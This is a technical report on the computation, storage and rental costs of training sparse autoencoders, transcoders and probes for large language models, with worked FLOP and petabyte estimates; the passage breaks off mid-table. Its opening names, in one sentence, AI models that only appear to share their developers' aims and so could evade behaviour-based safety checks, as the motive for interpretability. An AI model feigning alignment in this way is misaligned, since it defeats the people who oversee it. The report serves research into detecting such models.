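# Compute and storage costs of interpretability tools for large language models

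## What are these tools, and at which steps do they cost money?

Interpretability is machine-learning research into what happens inside a neural network, whereas ordinary testing looks only at the network's outputs. For large language models, the motive is often safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. They hope that examining a model's internals will catch such cases, but leave open whether present methods are good enough.

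Many of the tools are small neural networks that researchers train on recordings of a larger network's internal activations. This work takes computation, disk space and staff time, and much of the expense recurs with each new model.

### Inside the subject model

The subject model is the language model under study, and nearly all current ones are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out, each block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which carries information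 from layer to layer:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer the model turns this sum into a prediction of the next token.

An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one place, called a site, in one layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a set of tools for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses activations recorded at three sites per layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. The Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters has 42 layers, so each token yields 126 activations, each thousands of numbers long. A set of tools that covers many layers and sites is called a suite.

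### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to read an activation is one entry at a time. In the middle of an MLP, those entries are neurons, and most neurons stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

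The usual explanation is superposition. A feature is a concept that the subject model represents, such as "this text is in French", and the working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are almost at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks make use of this extra room. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when features were present most of the time, but when they were rare, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap.

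Overlapping features interfere with each other, so a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. Rare features seldom occur together, so the interference stays small, and a nonlinear step can remove much of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative numbers to zero (a ReLU) recovers both almost perfectly. Every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

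Elhage and colleagues knew the true features because they had made them up, and they said it was unclear how far the result carries over to real networks. Superposition may also not be the only reason that neurons respond to mixtures of things. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without it, and the neurons still did so, because a model can predict text better by representing several features ambiguously than by representing one cleanly and ignoring the others. They concluded that changing the architecture would not make language models fully readable, which leaves the job to tools that researchers fit after the model is trained.

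### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. The units are called latents, and the number of latents is the width, M. The expansion factor, c, is M divided by n, the length of the activation. Zhang and colleagues give 16 to 128 as the typical range for c.

The SAE has two halves. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues, the encoder turns an activation x into a list f of M latent values, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

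f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. In their version, the JumpReLU, every latent has its own learned threshold: a value above it passes through unchanged and a value below it becomes zero. Training then adjusts the matrices, the offsets b and the thresholds to make the following loss small:

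loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the number of active latents. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of latents, and nobody could interpret the result.

A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The activation has four entries, x = (1.7, 1.6, 0.3, 0.7), and the SAE has eight latents, so c = 2. The offset b_dec is zero. For this token, the encoder sets five latents to zero and leaves three active.

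| Latent | Direction | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) |
| Legal language | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Negation | (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | (0.4, 0, −0.3, 0) |
| Sum (x̂) | | | (1.6, 1.6, 0.3, 0.8) |

The rebuilt activation misses the first and last entries by 0.1 each, so the reconstruction error is 0.02. With λ = 0.05, the three active latents add a penalty of 0.15. A fourth could remove at most 0.02 of error and would add 0.05 to the penalty, so training tends to keep it off. The example also shows interference, because the directions for French and negation overlap. An English sentence with a negation of strength 0.5 would produce a reading of 0.24 along the French direction. A threshold of 0.3 on the French latent sets that false reading to zero and leaves the true value of 2.0 unchanged.

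Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained one with about 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65 percent of the latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

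A latent is something the SAE has learned, and it may or may not match a feature of the subject model. One feature can also be split over several latents, so the number of latents in an SAE (its width) is not a count of the features the model represents. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the latents are the model's own concepts.

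### Transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and probes

A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, like an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input and approximates the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, who explored the idea in 2024, describe it as a wider, sparsely active replacement for the original layer. Researchers can use it to trace how one latent feeds another across the MLP, which is hard to do with SAEs.

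In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers.

A probe is much simpler. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines it as a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's representations. The smallest probe has one weight per entry of the activation, plus an offset. Researchers must choose the property beforehand and supply labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the information is present but does not establish that the model uses it.

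### Counting the computation

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or FLOPs per second, measures a chip's speed. As a rule of thumb, running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs per token, and training it takes about 6N.

An appendix to *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, gives the reasoning. In the forward pass, the model performs one multiplication and one addition for each of its N weights, which makes 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each weight and with each input. Each of these two computations is about the same size as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4N operations and the total is 6N.

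*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) stated both rules early on. It also gave a formula for N, about 12 × layers × n², where n is the length of the residual stream. We calculated for this reference that a model with 32 layers and n = 4,096 has about 6.4 billion parameters, and needs about 13 billion FLOPs to process a token and 39 billion to train on one.

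The rules leave out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. According to the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, that part increases the computation by a fraction of roughly (text length) ÷ (12 × n). In the example above, this is 2 percent for texts of 1,024 tokens, but at 131,072 tokens it is more than twice the rest of the computation. Training runs have mostly used shorter texts, for which the rule is fairly accurate. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

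Erben and colleagues note that many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. They also note that language-model training typically reaches only 20 to 60 percent of its chips' peak speed, so the same number of FLOPs can take three times as long in one setting as in another.

### The five cost steps

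**Harvesting.** Researchers run the subject model on a large body of text and record its activations. This needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOPs per token, a third of what training takes, and a single run can supply activations from every site. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on 4 to 8 billion tokens and the widest on 16 billion. If the subject model had been trained on 10 trillion tokens, harvesting 8 billion would take about 0.03 percent of its training compute (this report's estimate, using 2N FLOPs per token for harvesting and 6N for training).

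**Storing.** Researchers can save the recordings to disk, then shuffle them and reuse them in many training runs. They can also feed the recordings straight into training and discard them, which saves disk space but requires recording them again for every later run.

**Training** is repeated at every site for SAEs and ordinary transcoders, because each site gets its own tool. Researchers often train several versions at the same site, with different widths and levels of sparsity. For activations of a given length, the compute scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps (Templeton et al.). Training a probe takes very little compute.

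**Labelling and checking.** A trained SAE's latents have no labels, so researchers collect the passages that activate each latent most strongly and have a language model or a person describe what the passages have in common. To check these descriptions, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate from 0 to 3 how well a description matched the text on which the latent fired. They also changed the values of latents to see whether the subject model's output shifted as expected from the description. Researchers can check the SAE as a whole by replacing the real activation with the rebuilt one and measuring how much worse the subject model becomes at predicting text.

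**Use on new text.** At this step, someone runs the finished tool on the conversations or documents they want to inspect. If the subject model is already processing the text for a user, its activations are already available, and the only added cost is running the tool. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that detects misuse this way. It runs on the activations from the model's ordinary forward pass, and a score above a set threshold can trigger a countermeasure. Tracing with a CLT costs more, because each prompt needs its own graph of how latents influence one another, and a researcher has to read it.

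### Which costs come back

Most of these costs recur with each new subject model, because a dictionary of directions from one model is generally of no direct use in another. Even two models that behave alike need not share directions. Elhage and colleagues note that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a model's word vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates.

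| Step | What the cost grows with | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting | Model size, tokens | With every new model |
| Storing | Activation length, tokens, sites, time on disk | With every new model, and for as long as the data stay |
| Training | Activation length, width, tokens, sites | With every new model |
| Labelling and checking | Number of latents | With every new set of latents |
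| Use on new text | Amount of text | With every text |

For any one model, the first four steps are worth their cost only if the tools get enough use afterward. Ameisen and colleagues defend the expense of CLTs this way, as a large initial cost spread over many later analyses.

A new version of an old model may not need SAEs trained from scratch. For the chat versions of Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025, *Gemma Scope 2*) took the SAEs of the corresponding base models and continued training them on chat data, which sped up the process and kept the latents interpretable. Many of the old labels would presumably still hold, though they would need checking.

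A developer's one-time costs are mostly for engineering: the code for harvesting activations and for training, the system that moves activations from disk to chips, and the prompts that produce and score labels. The developer can also reuse the collection of text and the labelled examples for a probe, but has to retrain the probe on each new model's activations.

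## How much computation does one sparse autoencoder take to train?

Training is the easiest of the five steps to quantify because an SAE is little more than two matrices. The activation length n, the SAE width M and the number of training tokens T determine the compute. Figures below without a named source are this report's own estimates.

### From parameters to FLOPs

The encoder matrix has n × M entries, and the decoder matrix has the same number. The offsets and thresholds add only about 2M more, so an SAE has roughly 2nM parameters. At the usual 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, the total is

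training compute ≈ 6 × 2nM × T = 12nMT

An SAE is simple enough to check this term by term. Multiplying one activation by an n × M matrix takes 2nM FLOPs. The forward pass has two of these products, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. The backward pass has four. Two compute the gradients of the matrices, one carries the error from the output back to the latents, and one carries it from the latents to the input. Together, the six products take 12nM FLOPs per activation.

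Training can mostly avoid the product that carries the error back to the input. The input is a recorded activation that training does not change, so the error there is needed only to update an offset that many SAEs subtract from the activation before encoding it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, sum the error over the whole batch before multiplying, so this step takes almost no computation. A strict count is therefore nearer 10nM. The optimiser, which updates the weights, also does some arithmetic for every parameter, but only once per batch. With batches of 4,096 tokens, this adds well under 1 percent to the total.

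The formula applies to dense training, in which the chip multiplies by every entry of both matrices even though nearly all latents are zero. Code that skips the inactive latents needs considerably less computation.

For a worked example, take an SAE on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, with n = 3,584, M = 131,072 and T = 8 billion:

parameters: 2nM ≈ 0.94 billion

FLOPs per token: 12nM ≈ 5.6 × 10⁹

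total: 12nMT ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

The SAE has about a tenth as many parameters as the model it describes, and it trains on far less text. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, which by the 6N rule took about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, or ten thousand times as much compute as training this SAE.

### A check against a measured speed

Lieberum and colleagues report a running time that can be used to test the formula. Their system processed a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE of this width in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. They report that the chips ran at about 50.8 percent of peak speed.

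According to the formula, one batch takes 12nM × 4,096 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs. Eight chips that finish it in 45 milliseconds run at a combined 5.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 6.4 × 10¹³ each. If that is 50.8 percent of the peak, the peak is 1.26 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip. Google's specification for the TPUv3 is 1.23 × 10¹⁴, which differs by about 3 percent. With 10nM in place of 12nM, the implied peak would be 1.05 × 10¹⁴.

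The match depends on assuming that n is 3,584. Lieberum and colleagues do not say which subject model or site the example comes from, but most of their SAEs of this width belong to Gemma 2 9B, so 3,584 is a reasonable guess. The formula seems accurate to within about 20 percent.

The 1.95 million batches in 8 billion tokens take a little over 24 hours at 45 milliseconds per batch. FLOPs predict training time less well for narrow SAEs. An SAE does little arithmetic on each activation, and Lieberum and colleagues found that for small SAEs, transferring data to the chips takes longer than the update itself. An SAE an eighth as wide may therefore need more than an eighth of the time.

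### Harvesting compared with training

Researchers must first run the subject model to harvest the activations on which the SAE trains. Gemma 2 9B has about 9.2 billion parameters, so harvesting activations for 8 billion tokens takes 2 × 9.2 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 3.3 times the compute needed to train the SAE. Researchers who need only a middle layer can stop the forward pass there and save about half, but harvesting still takes more compute than training.

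The balance depends strongly on width. For the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, the token budgets of Lieberum and colleagues imply the following estimates, with a full forward pass in each case:

| Width | Tokens | Training one SAE (FLOPs) | Harvesting (FLOPs) | Harvesting ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 26 |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 |
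| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.4 |

One harvest can serve many SAEs, however, while each SAE adds its own 12nMT. For k SAEs of equal size that use the same tokens,

harvesting ÷ training = 2N ÷ (12nM × k) = N ÷ (6nM × k)

Substituting Kaplan and colleagues' approximation N ≈ 12 × layers × n² simplifies this to 2 × layers ÷ (c × k), where c is the expansion factor, so the result doesn't depend on the size of the activations. By this formula, a model with 42 layers and SAEs with c = 37 breaks even at k = 2.3. The actual figure for Gemma 2 9B is 3.3, because its MLPs are larger than the approximation assumes and it has a large table of word vectors.

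Training therefore takes more compute than harvesting once there are four or more SAEs. Harvesting makes up 77 percent of the total for one SAE of width 131,072 and 45 percent for four. Its share falls to about 2.5 percent with one such SAE at each of the 126 sites, and to less than 1 percent with 500 SAEs. These shares assume that all the training runs use the same recordings, either by reading them from disk or by running at the same time. Lieberum and colleagues did this by having several training jobs draw on one shared supply of activations.

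### Wider or longer?

Compute depends on the product of M and T, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a wider SAE and a longer training run. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI each studied this tradeoff with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to many smaller runs to predict larger ones.

At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues varied the width (number of latents) and the number of training steps for SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, kept the other settings fixed, and compared the runs by training loss. With each compute budget split optimally between width and steps, the loss fell approximately as a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute reduced it by about the same factor. The best width and the best number of steps also followed power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. If they had grown equally fast, a tenfold increase in compute would have multiplied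 each by 3.2, but the measured trend favours somewhat more latents and somewhat fewer steps.

Anthropic used the fitted curves to set the length of its largest run, which trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million latents. Outsiders cannot convert the curves into FLOPs, because Anthropic does not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some of the plots. Anthropic also warns that the trend may change at larger compute budgets, and has little confidence that its loss is the best measure of a good dictionary.

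Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had a more basic objection to this method, which they call "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. It makes sense to stop training a language model at the point that gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget, because the model is used for its predictions. But SAEs are trained for their latents, and a wider SAE reaches a low error more easily because it has more latents to choose from. The group still fitted the lowest error against compute and found a power law, though the smallest SAEs were off the trend. They then measured how long an SAE of a given width has to train before it stops improving.

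The number of tokens needed to reach this point grew roughly as M^0.6 for GPT-2 small and M^0.65 for GPT-4. With these exponents, the compute, 12nMT, grows as M^1.6 to M^1.65, so doubling the width about triples the compute, and a tenfold increase in width multiplies it by 40 to 45. Gao and colleagues point out that the pattern must eventually break down, because the share of tokens from which each latent learns would approach zero. They suggest that training in practice would run for a length between the two extremes.

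They also fitted the error itself for GPT-4. Their SAEs use a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero (k here is the number of active latents). At convergence, the error as a fraction of the variance in the activations is

L(M, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln k · ln M) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With k = 32, the first term shrinks only as M^−0.16, while the second stays at about 0.20 regardless of width. Going from 131,072 latents to a million lowers the predicted error from 0.42 to 0.36, but training the wider autoencoder to convergence takes about 31 times as much compute. Raising k, the number of active latents, reduces the fixed term slightly, though the formula holds only for small k. Gao and colleagues had not expected a fixed term, and they mention unstructured noise in the activations as a possible cause.

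By this standard, Lieberum and colleagues trained their widest SAEs on rather few tokens. They increased the token budget fourfold between 16,384 latents and a million, whereas an exponent of 0.65 implies a fifteenfold increase, from 4 to 60 billion tokens. The comparison is loose because the subject models and SAE designs differ, and 4 billion tokens may have been more than the narrow SAEs needed.

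Gao and colleagues also lacked the compute to train OpenAI's largest SAE to convergence. It had 16 million latents and trained for 40 billion tokens on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's n. If it were 10,000, dense training would have taken about 8 × 10²² FLOPs, nearly 1,800 times the Gemma example, although the team's sparse code reduced the actual amount. The team also had to split the SAE into 512 parts to run it across many chips.

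The autoencoder was still far from capturing everything in that layer. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations there with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as they would expect from a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

### Latents that never fire

Dense training spends as much on a latent that is never active as on any other. Such dead latents tend to stay dead, because a latent with a value of zero does not affect the reconstruction and so receives no signal from the reconstruction error about how to improve. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, the share that never fired in ten million tokens rose steeply with width:

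| Width | Dead | Latents left alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The widest SAE is 32 times as wide as the narrowest but has only 11 times as many live latents. Training it takes 2.9 times as much compute per live latent, for each training token, as it would if none were dead. Some of the latents counted as dead may only be rarely active, since this test would usually count a latent as dead if it stands for something mentioned once in a hundred million tokens.

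Templeton and colleagues expected that better training procedures would reduce the number of dead latents, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI soon confirmed this. In tests without countermeasures, they found that up to 90 percent of latents were dead, compared with only 7 percent in their SAE with 16 million latents. Two changes account for most of the difference. They start training with each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, and they add a second task to the loss, which uses a few hundred of the dead latents, those closest to firing, to rebuild whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. This second task gives the dead latents a training signal they otherwise lack.

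The extra task adds about 10 percent to the compute. With 7 percent of latents dead, training then takes about 1.2 times the ideal compute per live latent, compared with 2.9 times for Anthropic's largest SAE. A live latent may still be hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues write that a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random, especially from GPT-4, did not yet correspond cleanly to one concept.

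### What one SAE costs a university group

Papers from 2026 show that almost any laboratory can train a single SAE on a small model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, where n is 2,304. Training each one on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on one Nvidia H100. Others of the same width, trained on 300 million tokens, took about 3 hours.

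Most of that time probably went into running the language model. By the formula, training the SAE on 1.5 billion tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Harvesting the activations takes between 4 × 10¹⁸ and 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, depending on whether the forward pass stops at the layer under study. The total is 12 to 22 percent of what an H100 could do at peak speed in the 12 hours, which is plausible for research code. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations, which required no language model, in 20 to 30 minutes each. Those SAEs were eight times narrower and were trained on 200 million samples, so the missing forward pass may not explain the whole difference.

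Larger dictionaries take more compute to train. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, used SAEs to select and order training examples for mathematical reasoning. They trained one SAE on a single layer of Qwen3-1.7B and another on a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, both with an expansion factor of 64 and the same 80 gigabytes of text. The first took 116 hours of A100 time and the second took 352, on the GPU generation before the H100.

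These two runs suggest caution when converting FLOPs into GPU-hours. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has shorter activations (n = 1,536, against 2,048), so its SAE is also narrower at the same expansion factor. If both runs used the same number of tokens, the formula gives this SAE a little over half the training compute of the other, yet it took three times as many GPU-hours. Jing and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the number of GPUs, the software settings and the speed of the data supply could all contribute.

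The table converts these times into costs, assuming round rental prices of $3 per hour for an H100 and $2 for an A100. The costs change in proportion to these prices. The last row applies the same method to the Gemma 2 9B example, assuming a full harvest and 40 percent of peak speed.

| SAE | Width | Text | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (Chanin) | 32,768 | 300 million tokens | 3 (H100) | $9 |
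| Gemma 2 2B (Chanin) | 32,768 | 1.5 billion tokens | 12 (H100) | $36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Jing and colleagues) | 131,072 | 80 GB | 116 (A100) | $230 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (Jing and colleagues) | 98,304 | 80 GB | 352 (A100) | $700 |
| Gemma 2 9B (estimate) | 131,072 | 8 billion tokens | 135 (H100) | $400 |

Of the $400 in the last row, training accounts for less than $100 and harvesting for the rest.

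Even these amounts of compute can determine whether a method is worth using. Jing and colleagues report that selecting examples with their SAE took 32.6 GPU-hours, while a rival method without SAEs took 277.4. They exclude SAE training from this comparison because it happens only once. If the 352 hours of training are included, the first use takes more compute than the rival method, and the SAE method saves compute only when the SAE or the selected data are reused. They add that public SAEs for Qwen models have since become available, so later groups would not need to train their own.

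Academic groups also reduce computation by training on little text. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained 36 SAEs for each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at six layers and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and a budget of 150 million tokens, less than 4% of what Lieberum and colleagues used at that width. For a model with 7.6 billion parameters and n = 3,584, training one such SAE takes about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and a full harvest of the same tokens takes over twenty times as much. Training on so few tokens may reduce quality, since Chanin cautions that even the SAEs trained on 300 million tokens may not have converged.

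## Why does training produce petabytes of data, and must they be stored?

Activations take up far more space than the text that produces them. A token of text needs about two bytes on disk. When Gemma 2 9B processes that token, the residual stream after each layer holds 3,584 numbers. At 32-bit precision each number needs four bytes, so the activations from one site take up 14,336 bytes per token. The activations from all 126 sites take up 1.8 megabytes per token, about 900,000 times the size of the token's text. Figures without a named source are this report's own estimates.

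### The storage formula

The size of a set of recordings is a plain product:

storage = n × b × T × S

n is the activation length, b the number of bytes per number, T the number of tokens and S the number of sites. The formula does not include the SAE's width, so developers can train a dictionary of 16,000 latents and one of a million on the same recordings, although they usually give the wider one more tokens.

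For one site of Gemma 2 9B and 8 billion tokens, the formula gives

3,584 × 4 × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

or 115 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues report about 100 TiB (a tebibyte, or TiB, is 1.1 terabytes, and a pebibyte, or PiB, is 1,024 TiB). Multiplying by 126 sites gives 12.8 PiB. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and n = 2,304, which adds 5.1 PiB for its 78 sites. The sum of 17.9 PiB is about 5 percent above the 17 PiB that Lieberum and colleagues give for all sites and layers of both models. Their whole project stored about 20 PiB, and Google DeepMind (2025) puts its successor, Gemma Scope 2, at about 110 petabytes.

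A transcoder needs more data per layer than an SAE trained at one site, because it trains on both the input and the output of the MLP. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs both for every layer at once.

### Keep the recordings or make them again?

A developer who wants to train a second SAE on the same site can read the saved activations from disk or run the subject model again. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general, though the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. Storage also let them try new sparsity levels and retrain SAEs whenever they wanted.

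They name three conditions that would favour regeneration: disk space is limited, the disks are too slow to keep the chips busy, or the developer knows every training setting in advance and so doesn't need to come back to the data. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, used regeneration, generating activations during training without saving them to disk. These activations take 8 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision.

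Storing activations can also save time. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in its software library for training CLTs. Reading activations from disk was faster than computing them, but initially writing them to disk was slow. Storage therefore saved time only after the activations had been reused enough times, and that number depended on how many machines wrote them in parallel.

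Lieberum and colleagues do not show their cost calculation, and rental prices give quite a different result. Large cloud providers have long charged about $20 per terabyte per month for standard storage. At that price, a petabyte costs $20,000 per month, and the 17 PiB about $380,000. Storing the activations from one site of Gemma 2 9B costs $2,300 per month. Regenerating them for 8 billion tokens takes about 100 hours on an H100 at 40 percent of peak speed, which costs $310 at $3 per hour. Storing that site's activations is therefore cheaper only if they are used again within about four days.

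At this regeneration cost, the finding of Lieberum and colleagues holds only if storage costs at most about $0.80 per terabyte-month for data kept ten days, or $0.08 for data kept a hundred days. Google presumably pays much less for its own disks than a cloud customer does. Its forward pass may also have cost much more than the one assumed here, since the team used 32-bit precision throughout. The finding may well be right for Google, but a university group that rents storage would need to redo the calculation with its own prices.

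Storing activations becomes more economical relative to regenerating them as the subject model grows, because the compute to regenerate a token's activations grows roughly with layers × n², where n is the model's width, whereas the size of a stored activation grows only with n. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The job took six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, which would cost about $1,400 at $3 per GPU-hour. The compressed activations fill 33 terabytes, which cost $660 per month to store, so keeping them is cheaper than regenerating them once for about two months.

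Recording more sites has the opposite effect, because a full forward pass costs about the same for 126 sites as for one, while storage costs 126 times as much. At the prices above, it takes less than an hour for the cost of storing activations from every site of Gemma 2 9B to exceed the cost of regenerating them. A developer could avoid storing activations by training all 126 SAEs alongside the forward pass, but the SAEs would all have to fit in the chips' memory at once. At a width of 131,072, they have 118 billion parameters in total. Training in 32-bit precision takes about 16 bytes per parameter (the weight, its gradient and two running averages for the optimiser), so a single level of sparsity would need 1.9 terabytes, the memory of 24 H100s. If the activations are on disk, the developer can train the SAEs one after another on far fewer chips.

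### Reading and shuffling

SAE training steps are short, and each needs a new batch of long vectors. Lieberum and colleagues found that training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk. This agrees with their reported step time of 45 milliseconds, because a batch of 4,096 activations is 59 megabytes, and reading one every 45 milliseconds takes 1.3 gigabytes (1.2 GiB) per second.

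Each activation brings n × b bytes and takes 12nM FLOPs to train on, so n cancels out of the required reading speed:

bytes per second = b × (FLOPs per second) ÷ 12M

Narrow SAEs and fast chips therefore need the most disk bandwidth. At the same chip speed, an SAE with 16,384 latents would need about 10 gigabytes per second, eight times as much as one with 131,072. With eight H100s running at 40 percent of peak, even the wider SAE would need 8 gigabytes per second.

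The load on the disks would multiply if several SAEs at the same site each read the data separately, as when researchers try several levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this with shared data servers. Each server reads its own slice of the recordings, keeps batches in memory and sends them to all the training jobs at that site, so five jobs add no more load than one. The jobs run at different speeds, and some crash and restart. A job that falls behind can get the batches it missed when the server loops through the data again. As a result, different SAEs may be trained on different data, or on the same data in a different order, which the team accepted in exchange for efficiency.

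The recorded activations also need shuffling, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and a batch in the original order would cover only a handful of topics. A perfect shuffle of 100 TiB would require reading activations from random places across the disks. Lieberum and colleagues instead shuffled within groups of about a million activations, and McDougall and colleagues used the same method for Gemma Scope 2. For Gemma 2 9B, such a group is about 14 gigabytes, which fits easily in a server's memory. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that a perfect shuffle would bring no significant improvement, but did not check this systematically. *Llama Scope*, which stored no activations on disk, kept a buffer of them in memory and refilled and reshuffled it whenever training had used up half.

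### Training repeatedly on the same activations

So far, T has stood for both the number of activations the SAE processes during training and the number of different activations that must be harvested and stored. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) separates the two. An SAE can process N_total = 1.28 billion activations by going through a buffer of U = 20 million 64 times. The compute for training the SAE depends on N_total, while harvesting and storage depend on U.

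This must have a limit, because an SAE cannot learn a feature that never occurs in the buffer. If tokens were independent, a feature that occurs in a fraction p of them would have a (1 − p)^U chance of being missing from U activations, however many passes training makes through the buffer. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so Koriagin and colleagues treat this calculation only as a reason to run the experiment.

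The experiment used 96 SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, one for each combination of four widths (16,000 to 128,000 latents), three training lengths (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations) and eight buffer sizes. The largest buffer held enough activations that none had to be reused during training, and the smallest held 1/128 as many. All the SAEs kept an average of 32 latents active per token. Quality was measured by explained variance, the share of the variance in a million unseen activations that the SAE's reconstructions account for.

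Very small buffers reduced SAE quality. At the shortest training length, the narrowest SAE explained 0.580 of the variance after 128 passes through a million activations, compared with 0.639 when all the data was fresh. Quality rose quickly as the buffer grew, then levelled off. The table shows, for the longest training length, the smallest buffer that came within 0.005 of the best result for each width. Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 TiB at 16-bit precision.

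| Width | Best explained variance | Buffer needed | Passes | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 | 152.6 GiB |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
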